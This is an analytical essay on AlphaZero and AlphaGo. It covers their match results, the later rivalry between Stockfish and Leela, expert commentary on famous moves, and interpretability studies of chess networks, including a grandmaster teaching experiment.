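In shogi AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, and 98.2% of those in which it moved first. It also beat Elmo at the much faster pace of the Japanese computer championship, and beat another strong program, Aperyqhapaq. With a hundredth of Elmo's time, less than two minutes per game, it still won 46% of its games against Elmo. In Go it won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

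DeepMind ran all of these matches internally. When a member of the computer chess forum TalkChess asked for the program so that outsiders could test it, Lai replied in *Alphazero news* that it was too closely tied to Google's systems to release, and that the published algorithms were what mattered. Kaufman thought Stockfish 10, which came out shortly before the *Science* paper, would probably beat AlphaZero under tournament conditions, but nobody outside DeepMind could test this.

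### What the scores leave out

AlphaZero beat Stockfish under every reasonable set of conditions, so human chess knowledge was clearly not necessary for beating the best engines of 2016 and 2017. Stockfish evaluated positions using features that grandmasters had specified, while AlphaZero had learned without any. The matches don't show that doing without human knowledge was an advantage, because AlphaZero also had a different search, different hardware and a neural network where Stockfish 8 had a handwritten formula. DeepMind did not enter a version with the same search, hardware and network that had learned from human games.

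Match scores, like Elo ratings, don't show whether AlphaZero's moves were new, and even a new move need not be the reason it won. Finding new moves means going through the games, and few of them are public. DeepMind released 10 games in 2017 and 210 in 2018, including 110 from the 1,000-game match. The 20 games it highlighted in 2018 were the favourites of the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, so they are useful for finding remarkable moves but a poor basis for estimating how often AlphaZero played them.

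The matches give only a little evidence about how AlphaZero found its moves. When it won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions, so it can't have won by searching more of them. Silver and colleagues suggest that it "may compensate" for the smaller number by concentrating on the most promising lines. They also trace one search from the first published game, with snapshots between a hundred and a million simulations, in which AlphaZero considered pushing one pawn and eventually pushed another. This shows that a longer search could change its choice in that position, but not whether the winning moves usually came from the network's first suggestion or from the search.

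### Leela Chess Zero and the return of Stockfish

Outsiders could eventually test AlphaZero's method, though not the program itself. In January 2018 Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced Leela Chess Zero, which follows DeepMind's published design and uses volunteers' computers to play its training games. In its first TCEC appearance that April, it lost 25 of its 28 games in the lowest division, and its only win came when the opposing program crashed. Thirteen months later it won the championship by beating the then-current version of Stockfish in the 100-game final.

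I consider Leela's matches against Stockfish stronger evidence for self-play than DeepMind's own matches, because the organisers had no stake in the result and Stockfish's developers could enter their latest version. Leela still ran on graphics cards and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so the argument about hardware continued.

Kaufman predicted in 2018 that the strongest engine would combine a neural network with the traditional alpha-beta search. Stockfish did this in 2020, when its developers kept the fast search and added NNUE, a small network quick enough to score positions on an ordinary processor. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes great anticipation about what this "self-learning component" would do. Stockfish beat Leela 54.5–45.5 that season, but it had also won the season before, 53.5–46.5, without the network, so those two finals don't show that the network made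 the difference.

| TCEC final | Ended | Winner | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season 14 | February 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 50.5–49.5 |
| Season 15 | May 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 |
| Season 17 | April 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 |
| Season 18 | July 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 53.5–46.5 |
| Season 19 | October 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 54.5–45.5 |
| Season 28 | September 2025 | Stockfish | Leela | 57.5–42.5 |
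| Season 29 | April 2026 | Stockfish | Reckless | 59–41 |

Stockfish has won every TCEC season from 18 to 29, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It scored 57.5% against Leela in 2025, almost exactly what AlphaZero scored against Stockfish 8. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because TCEC starts games from uneven openings to avoid too many draws and has each engine play both sides.

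Leela had played about 2.5 billion games against itself by mid-2025, more than fifty times as many as AlphaZero, so a lack of training games doesn't explain the gap. Leela is also no longer a straight copy of AlphaZero, because its developers replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and now train most new networks on stored data from earlier self-play.

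In 2026 Leela missed the final. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the qualifying division scores as Stockfish 35, Reckless 34 and Leela 31, from 56 games each. Reckless, by Arseniy Surkov, first applied to enter TCEC in 2024.

Leela drew its short match with Stockfish in that division, but in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, Blass (2026) gave little weight to so few games. He pointed instead to the six finals Leela lost between 2022 and 2025, in which it scored between 41.5 and 48, always more than Reckless's 41. Leela has also slipped in Chess.com's championship, from second in a 2025 rapid event to fifth in its 2026 successor.

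DeepMind's 2018 announcement called AlphaZero the strongest player in history in chess, shogi and Go. Judging by Leela, that is probably no longer true for chess. The strongest chess engine is now Stockfish, which uses a kind of search that AlphaZero did not. But Stockfish reached its present strength with a learned evaluation, so its lead does not show that the handwritten chess knowledge AlphaZero beat in 2017 was better.

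## What expert players found in the games

Strong players have gone through many of the published games move by move and explained what surprised them. Their commentaries, like medical case reports on single patients, can show that something happened, and sometimes how, but not how often. To judge originality, we also need to know whether earlier players had tried the same idea and what they thought of it.

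### Move 37

The most famous case comes from AlphaGo, which learned from human games before it improved through self-play. The case did a lot to start the argument about machine originality, but it is not a clean test of AlphaZero's method.

AlphaGo played black in its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016, and opened strangely. *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (Kierulf, 2016), a post by a developer of Go software, listed the oddities the same day. At move 13 the program played at the top, although professionals would have extended along the bottom first. At move 15 it played a peep, a stone that threatens to cut two enemy stones apart, much earlier than usual. Lee placed move 36 on the fourth line from the right edge, and AlphaGo placed move 37 diagonally against it, on the fifth line.

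Players call this a shoulder hit and use it to press an enemy stone down towards the edge. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), professionals accepted the shoulder hit on the third and fourth lines but considered it bad on the fifth. Stones on the third line secure territory at the edge, and stones on the fourth build influence towards the centre. Pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, which players thought gave away too much.

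*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of the reaction to the move. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and was in Seoul, recalls that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was in DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the match. Baker paused, taken aback, and the people there spent the next hour or two trying to work out the plan. Both accounts were given years later, and Lanctot admits that he did not understand how unexpected the move was until he saw the public reaction.

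Not every professional seems to have been impressed. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a strong amateur wrote after the game that they had seen comments saying Gu Li (a leading Chinese professional) and others had laughed at one move. The post mentions a shoulder hit just before this, but it is unclear whether that was the move.

Google announced after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. *Machine creativity* (Albert Silver, 2016) quotes David Silver's account of looking up the figure after the game in the network that imitated human players. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so someone choosing a point at random would have picked this one about thirty times as often. The network had learned that people avoid such a move. But it had learned this from players on an online server, and it would also give a very low probability to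 a terrible move.

Lee was out of the room when AlphaGo played the move, and he took more than ten minutes to answer it. He later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

Move 37's part in the win is harder to establish. Kierulf argued that day that it made sense of the odd stones AlphaGo played earlier, and noted that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in that area. Lee resigned after 211 moves. But American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) quotes him as saying that he had not felt ahead at any point in the game, so AlphaGo might have won without the move.

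The best evidence that the move was good came three years later from KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go through self-play without human games. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played one other exchange first and then the same move. KataGo uses a similar method to AlphaGo's, so it may share some of its blind spots, but it did not learn the move by imitating human players.

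### Move 78

Lee also lost the third game, and with it the match. In the fourth, playing White, he took territory near the edges, let AlphaGo build a large area of influence in the centre, and invaded late. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank who commentated on the match, saw the same strategy in the games of Honinbo Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master. Redmond said that Lee had been trying it without success since the second game.

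Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two black stones in the middle of AlphaGo's area. AlphaGo answered it badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, wrote during the game that the program made the mistake at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate dropped only around move 87. AlphaGo later resigned.

Google put the odds of move 78 at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. This may help explain the mistake, because a tree search guided by human-like probabilities spends little time on an opponent's moves that are rated very unlikely.

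Commentators called move 78 brilliant, but after reviewing the game, Redmond was convinced that it did not work. Amateurs in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* argued over whether AlphaGo could have refuted it by answering one point to the side. If Redmond was right, the move won because AlphaGo replied badly, so a surprising move can win without being sound. Move 37 has held up better under later analysis, although move 78 had a much clearer effect on the result.

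### Corner sequences and the second line

Move 37 and move 78 each depended on an unusual position. AlphaGo's changes to the opening were more general, because similar corner positions come up in almost every game. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes several of these changes.

The best-known finding in Go concerns the early 3-3 invasion. A stone on the fourth line from both edges of a corner leaves room for the opponent to invade on the third line from both edges. Players had always known about this invasion but rarely played it in the opening, because the textbook continuation gives the invader a small, safe corner and the opponent a strong wall facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo invaded early and left out the last few exchanges of the textbook sequence. This made its corner slightly less secure but also left the opponent's wall weaker, and AlphaGo could play the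 remaining exchanges later if it needed to.

AlphaGo also departed from the usual play in the "Magic Sword", a very complicated family of corner sequences. It often let the opponent shut it in, took territory as compensation, and treated the opponent's wall as a possible target. Baker and Fan write that most players would not have considered this line. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best professionals, soon tried it in a tournament and won.

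In one game, AlphaGo crawled along the second line with six stones in a row. The stones earned about four points of territory and gave White strength and influence, so most players would have rejected the sequence at once. But the crawl also kept White's stones separated, and over the following moves AlphaGo gradually wore down White's influence from above and below.

Baker and Fan Hui also say that AlphaGo usually followed modern human corner play, as a program trained on human games would. They would be expected to emphasise what was new, since Baker worked at DeepMind and Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten, advised the company.

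AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver says that over 40 days of training the program discovered all the corner sequences that humans played, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. It gave up, for example, a knight's-move pincer, in which a player attacks a stone from both sides. The published evidence is narrower than Silver's "all". The AlphaGo Zero paper illustrates five human sequences that the program found and five that it favoured at different stages.

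Human masters had sometimes reached the same judgement as AlphaGo first. Fan (2016), commenting on the fifth game against Lee in *Challenge Match*, discusses one of AlphaGo's favourite corner sequences, which shuts Black into the corner. Another professional, Chang Hao, pointed out that Go Seigen had thought the sequence clearly good for White. Go Seigen, who died in 2014, was one of the few professionals who strongly emphasised the centre of the board.

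In a remark that Halina quotes, Lee said AlphaGo had shown that moves people thought creative "were actually conventional". He found this even more surprising than the new moves.

### AlphaZero's style in chess

In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, an editorial for *Science*, Garry Kasparov (2018) writes that AlphaZero put the activity of its pieces ahead of material (the total value of the pieces on the board) and chose positions that looked risky and aggressive to him. He had expected machines to approach perfection through endless dry manoeuvring and draws, and was pleased to see "a dynamic, open style like my own".

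His comparison suggests that the style had a human precedent, as does Matthew Sadler's remark, in DeepMind's 2018 announcement, that studying the games was "like discovering the secret notebooks of some great player from the past". Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer* (2019).

**Advancing the rook's pawn.** AlphaZero often pushed the rook's pawn, which starts in front of the rook on the edge of the board, towards the enemy king. This can weaken the shelter of its own king, but a pawn deep in enemy territory takes away a square the other king may need for the rest of the game. Attackers had long pushed rook's pawns to open lines against a castled king, and Bent Larsen, a leading Danish grandmaster of the 1960s and 1970s, was well known for advancing them. AlphaZero advanced the pawn more often and would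 leave it deep in enemy territory for a long time.

Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. AlphaZero would fall behind in this count early in a game to make its pieces more active, which helped it much later. The world champions Mikhail Tal and Tigran Petrosian had made similar sacrifices decades earlier, Tal mostly to attack and Petrosian often to restrict his opponent's pieces.

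**Restricting the enemy king and pieces.** Sadler says AlphaZero tried to maximise the mobility of its own pieces and minimise its opponent's. José Raúl Capablanca also restricted an opponent's piece in a famous 1919 game. He shut a bishop behind a wall of pawns and played on the other side of the board, where he was in effect a piece ahead.

Sadler thought AlphaZero stood out most in positions with no concrete line to calculate, where he said traditional engines could drift. He also noted that it played in this style from many different openings.

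In shogi, Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major titles, was struck that AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board. This goes against shogi theory and seemed to put the king in danger, but AlphaZero remained in control.

### A win against Stockfish, step by step

One of the ten games in DeepMind's 2017 preprint contains all three chess themes. AlphaZero had the white pieces.

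1. On move 6, AlphaZero pushed a central pawn to a square where it would soon lose it. In return its pieces came out quickly. Grandmasters already played this sacrifice.
2. On moves 21 and 22, AlphaZero moved a rook deep into Stockfish's half of the board and then sideways to a square close to the black king. One of AlphaZero's pawns protected the rook there, and no black pawn could chase it away.
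3. Between moves 31 and 42, it pushed its rook's pawn three squares, until the pawn attacked the square directly in front of Stockfish's king.
4. On move 44, Stockfish captured a second pawn with its queen. AlphaZero attacked the queen, which retreated to the corner beside its own king.
5. On move 47, AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight. Two moves later it put its other rook on the diagonal that was the corner queen's only way out.

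AlphaZero was now four points behind by the usual count of piece values, with a queen, a rook, a bishop and four pawns against a queen, two rooks and six pawns. But Stockfish's king had no legal move, and its queen had only two. The queen could go to a square where a pawn could take it, or capture the rook and be captured in return, so only AlphaZero could use its queen to attack on the rest of the board.

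Stockfish could only shuffle its rooks and push its spare pawns, and AlphaZero captured two of those pawns. Stockfish gave up its queen for the rook on move 56, and AlphaZero won on move 60.

Aron Nimzowitsch won a celebrated game in 1923 in a similar way, by leaving his opponent with a full set of pieces but no useful moves. AlphaZero's game came from the first match, in which Stockfish had the short thinking time and small memory that its developers complained about. With more of both, Stockfish might have kept its queen out of the corner. The game is good evidence of how AlphaZero played, but weaker evidence that the plan would beat the best defence.

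### Rediscovered, revalued and new

In the table, "rediscovered" means strong players already used the idea and thought it good. "Revalued" means they knew the idea but mostly thought it bad, badly timed or of limited use. "New" means the experts who described the idea did not point to an earlier human example.

| Idea | Program | What people had done before | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard corner sequences | AlphaGo Zero | Professionals played them regularly | Rediscovered |
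| Material given up for activity | AlphaZero | Tal, Petrosian and Kasparov did it | Rediscovered |
| Shutting pieces out of the game | AlphaZero | Capablanca and Nimzowitsch won famous games with it | Rediscovered |
| Long-term use of the rook's pawn | AlphaZero | Larsen and others did it, but less often | Revalued |
| King in the centre in shogi | AlphaZero | Theory advised against it | Revalued |
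| Shutting Black into the corner | AlphaGo | Go Seigen favoured it | Revalued |
| Early 3-3 invasion | AlphaGo | Players knew it and thought it too early | Revalued, with a new continuation |
| Fifth-line shoulder hit | AlphaGo | Players knew the shape and rejected it | Revalued |
| Second-line crawl as a corner sequence | AlphaGo | A proverb warned against the second line | New |
| Later corner sequences | AlphaGo Zero | Professionals had not known them | New |

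It is debatable how original move 37 was. Redmond said it was very different from anything he had seen, and Silver describes it as outside human knowledge of the game. But a convention against fifth-line shoulder hits implies that people had considered them, so AlphaGo's contribution was evaluating this one as good.

Whether a move counts as new also depends on how specifically it is described. Almost every long game of Go reaches a position that nobody has seen before, so a move in its exact position is nearly always new, but the same move described only as "a shoulder hit" is very old. The useful description is between these two, at the level where players talk about ideas and conventions. At that level, the programs mostly changed how highly people valued moves they already knew. Finding out that a rejected move is good can still be original, since nobody had told the program it was good.

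### Selection and hindsight

Commentators write about games that interest them, so an odd move that leads to a quiet draw rarely gets an article. DeepMind also chose most of the material. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (2016), in the American Go E-Journal, reports that the company published Fan's analysis of AlphaGo's five games with Lee and three it played against itself. Sadler and Regan worked from thousands of AlphaZero games, most of which other players can't check.

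Commentators usually know who won, which makes it easy to find a deep purpose in the winner's moves. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a page from the time of the Lee match, notes that chess programs have found many errors in classic commentaries on human games.

The Go commentaries had an additional problem, because Fan could see AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning. In the fifth game, AlphaGo played an exchange at move 58 that looked like a blunder because it let a group of its stones die. Fan found that the estimate had barely changed and concluded that AlphaGo was by no means behind. He may well have been right, since AlphaGo went on to win. But in the fourth game, the estimate was still about 70% when AlphaGo played the losing move. The estimate is useful evidence, but it isn't enough on its own to judge AlphaGo's moves.

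Fan and his colleagues did not consider every strange move brilliant. In Fan's commentary on a game AlphaGo played against itself, the world champions Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang describe one early exchange as unusual but say that it loses nothing. The same is probably true of many novel moves.

Counting can avoid some of these biases. *Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits* (2020) compares 55 games that AlphaGo played against itself with 73,522 professional games from 1940 to January 2017, measuring how far each stone lands from the previous one. AlphaGo moved to a distant part of the board much more often than professionals, who did so slightly more often than players on online servers. From this, the paper concludes that AlphaGo's skill far exceeded that of humans. The difference in style appears real and fits Halina's observation that AlphaGo left corner sequences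 early, but it does not establish greater skill, because a weak player can also jump around the board.

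## What is inside the network, and whether grandmasters can learn it

Commentators can only infer how a program chooses its moves from the moves themselves, but researchers at DeepMind could also examine the calculations inside the trained network. They first looked in AlphaZero's chess network for ideas that human players already had, such as king safety. Later they searched it for ideas that human players lacked, and tried to teach some of these to four grandmasters.

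### Reading a concept with a linear probe

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into a list of numbers. In chess, the input has 7,616 numbers (119 grids of 64 squares), and the last main layer has 16,384. These numbers have no labels. A linear probe is a simple formula for estimating a particular concept from them.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained a separate probe for each concept. One of the simplest is the bishop pair, which a player has while both bishops are still on the board. The probe multiplies each number in a layer by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

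probability of a bishop pair = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Here the z are the layer's numbers, the w are the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a quantity such as king safety, the probe leaves out σ and predicts the quantity directly.

The researchers fitted each probe's weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. A penalty pushed most weights towards zero, so each probe relied on few numbers. AlphaZero's network did not change. They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved during training, to find where and when each concept became readable. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation, and the researchers wrote 116 more.

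A probe might succeed only because the concept is easy to calculate from the board, so the researchers also ran the probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from either of these. For example, the bishop pair is clearest in the middle and later layers, late in training, according to the summary in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

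Researchers had already found human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks had learned from data that people made. AlphaZero had no such data, so it developed ideas people already knew without being given them, just as it had rediscovered known openings.

### Material first, king safety later

McGrath and colleagues also measured which human concepts helped to predict the network's own evaluation of a position. They fitted v ≈ tanh(w · c + b), where v is the network's value, c is a list of human concept scores, w is the list of their weights, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. A concept with a large weight helps to predict the value at that stage of training.

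| Training steps (out of 1 million) | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space (control of territory) began to predict the value |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to count a little |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network's probabilities shifted quickly towards common human openings |
| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility counted much more, and probes could read many more concepts |
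| 128,000 | The weights for each piece settled near the values in chess textbooks |

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the study's authors, reached a similar account by comparing games between versions of AlphaZero before he had seen the other results. He found that the version from step 16,000 misjudged exchanges of pieces, and it lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. He thought the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 128,000 was in king safety, especially in judging which attacks would succeed.

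Some mismatches between AlphaZero and the human concepts may reflect differences in how AlphaZero and Stockfish search. Among the most extreme errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score were 12 positions that the probe rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture.

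### AlphaZero's openings and the human record

In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone began by pushing the king's pawn two squares, and players gradually adopted other first moves. AlphaZero went in the opposite direction during training, starting with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and then narrowing them down.

McGrath and colleagues measured the spread of players' moves with entropy, which is 0 bits if players always choose the same move and 4.32 bits if all 20 possible moves are equally likely. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

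| | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, late 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero, before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after 1 million steps | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |

The comparison is a little unfair to people. The human record covers many fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's figures follow one player from its beginner stage onward. Those figures also come from its policy before any search, and its training deliberately encouraged variety.

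Retraining AlphaZero could change its favourite opening. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can answer on move 3 with a knight move (the Berlin defence) or by pushing a pawn to chase White's bishop. Players long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it, and many now consider the two equally good. In four training runs, the network gave the Berlin 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%, and the pawn move 89.2%, 2.0%, 4.6% and 85.8%, respectively. A strong preference in a single trained network can therefore be an accident of that run, and someone who saw only the second run might have credited AlphaZero with discovering that the Berlin was best.

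### What a probe cannot show

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information to choose a move. The study's preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), warns that probing finds correlation and "not causation in any forms". Stockfish's score for imbalance, which depends on the mix of pieces each side has, is a likely example of unused information. A probe can read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last main layer, and it has almost no weight in predicting the value.

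To find out whether a network uses something, researchers have to change its activity and see whether the output changes. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) did this with Leela's transformer network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They first fed each layer's output directly into the part of the network that produces move probabilities, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 chess puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not.

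These "forgotten" puzzles often required a sacrifice, and the last layers usually replaced it with a quieter move. In 97% of them, the network assigned a higher value to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move it chose. Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the activity near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela's network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved, so giving more weight to threats was sometimes useful.

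The network fails on the forgotten puzzles when it runs without search. When Sandmann and colleagues added Leela's training search, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. The network would probably have learned the right answers if such positions had come up in its training games.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) uses the same kind of intervention to study how far ahead Leela's network looks. Cruz replaced the activity for one square with activity from a slightly altered position and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. The squares where pieces would land later affected the network's choice up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the effect at that distance was weak. Some positions had two good continuations, and when Cruz disrupted the squares for one, the network often switched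 to the other. Probes could also detect the opponent's future replies, but the interventions did not clearly show that the network used them.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues went further and split all of Leela's layers into thousands of simpler features, such as "a square this bishop can reach". They examined a position in which White can checkmate at once with the queen. The network gave the mating move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. By switching features off one at a time, they traced the preference for the capture to too much weight on a pawn's defensive role. This overrating of defence fits what Sandmann and colleagues found, but it comes from a detailed study of one position.

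Human concepts may also become harder to detect towards the end of a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a strong chess transformer that had learned from Stockfish's evaluations. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Their conclusion that the network's thinking becomes "alien" goes beyond the evidence, because the last layers may simply be converting the results of earlier layers into a choice of move.

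*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) cites evidence that the middle layers of Go networks can be used to predict which technical terms human commentators will use about a position. A network can also hold information about how people play. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) connects KataGo to a language model and trains the pair on 8,000 positions to predict the moves of human amateurs. With access to KataGo's internal activity, the largest version matched the human move 48% of the time for mid-level players and 50% for strong ones. When the language model was given only a written list of KataGo's top moves, the figures were 36% and 39%.

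### Searching for ideas that have no human name

Probing starts from a list of human concepts, so it can't find an idea that is missing from the list. McGrath and colleagues tried splitting the network's activity into recurring patterns without such a list, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, began with AlphaZero's search instead. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of moves and many rejected ones. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it increases something, such as the activity of its pieces, there should be a trace of this in the network's numbers. Schut and colleagues therefore look for a list of weights, v, such that

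v · z(preferred line, step t) > v · z(rejected line, step t)

at every step t, where z is the network's activity after that step. Many lists of weights can satisfy this, so they choose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers. Along the preferred line they are (2, 1, 0) and then (3, 1, 1), and along the rejected line (1, 1, 0) and then (1, 2, 1). The weights (1, 0, 0) separate the two lines, scoring the preferred one 2 and 3 and the rejected one 1 and 1. The weights (1, −1, 0) also work, but the method chooses the simpler list. The real network has thousands of numbers, and each preferred line has to score higher than several rejected ones that branch off at different points. For plans that avoid something, the researchers instead require the preferred line to score lower. They ignore pairs of lines that the search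 rated about equally.

The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late by running the method on positions from its games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the black king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to its own first rank to regroup on the other side of the board.

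### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Most of the candidate concepts were useless or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker network could learn them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained a second copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to measure how much training on AlphaZero's play would help in general.

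This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The students learned faster from the surviving concepts than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

The researchers then looked for concepts new to people by comparing the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on grandmasters' games. They first counted the independent directions in which each set of activity varied. In the last main layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, about 5% fewer. The same count for the raw positions was almost equal (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games), so the extra variety did not come simply from more varied positions.

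To score a single concept, they rebuilt its weights from the main directions in each set of games and compared the errors:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed the second test only if its score was positive for every number of directions tried. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teaching test and 17 or 18 passed both.

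The novelty score is a weak test of whether an idea is missing from the human record. Schut and colleagues found the concepts in AlphaZero's own searches, so it's not surprising that nearly three-quarters passed by fitting AlphaZero's games better than human games. The score also doesn't involve looking for the idea in old games or books. The researchers chose it because any description in words would make a new idea sound familiar. That is a real difficulty, but the score still doesn't settle whether people had the idea before.

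### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

Four grandmasters, all of whom had held or currently held world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the same bishop to g5 instead, a move that players write as 9.Bg5. Its calculation continued as follows:

1. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3. It is now on the square the grandmaster chose, but Black's pawn has moved.
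2. Black castles. White captures on d4 with a knight, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes that pawn.
3. Black moves a knight to g4, which opens a line for a bishop to attack White's queen.
4. White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes back.

White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of 3 points by the usual count. Schut and colleagues report that White is nevertheless better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. Without that pawn, White would be losing.

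Players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. The researchers say that combining the two surprised the grandmaster, who called the idea "useful" but "not natural". In Boden's terms, this is combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. The line doesn't show that the grandmaster's move was bad, since White could play it and never sacrifice the queen.

### The grandmasters' scores

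Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the players what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
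| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The journal article gives the last player's second score as 7 of 15, but it may be 7 of 16. The article reports a gain of only 6 percentage points, which fits 16 puzzles and the 44% in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The total would then be 24 of 52, which makes little difference.

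All four players improved, but the numbers are small. One player accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose eight times and fell twice, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but all the answers came from four people.

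### Did they learn something new to humans?

The study had no control group. Nobody took the second test after studying unrelated AlphaZero positions or after no lesson at all, so practice could explain some of the gain. The puzzles came from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and a player who had seen a dozen of them might have learned only to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They consider this less likely for players who look for such moves all the time, and call the result a proof of concept.

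In the experiment with networks, the concept lessons worked better than lessons using random positions. But the concept lessons also improved the student networks' play in unrelated positions, so at least some of what they taught was general. A similar comparison with grandmasters would be the most useful next experiment.

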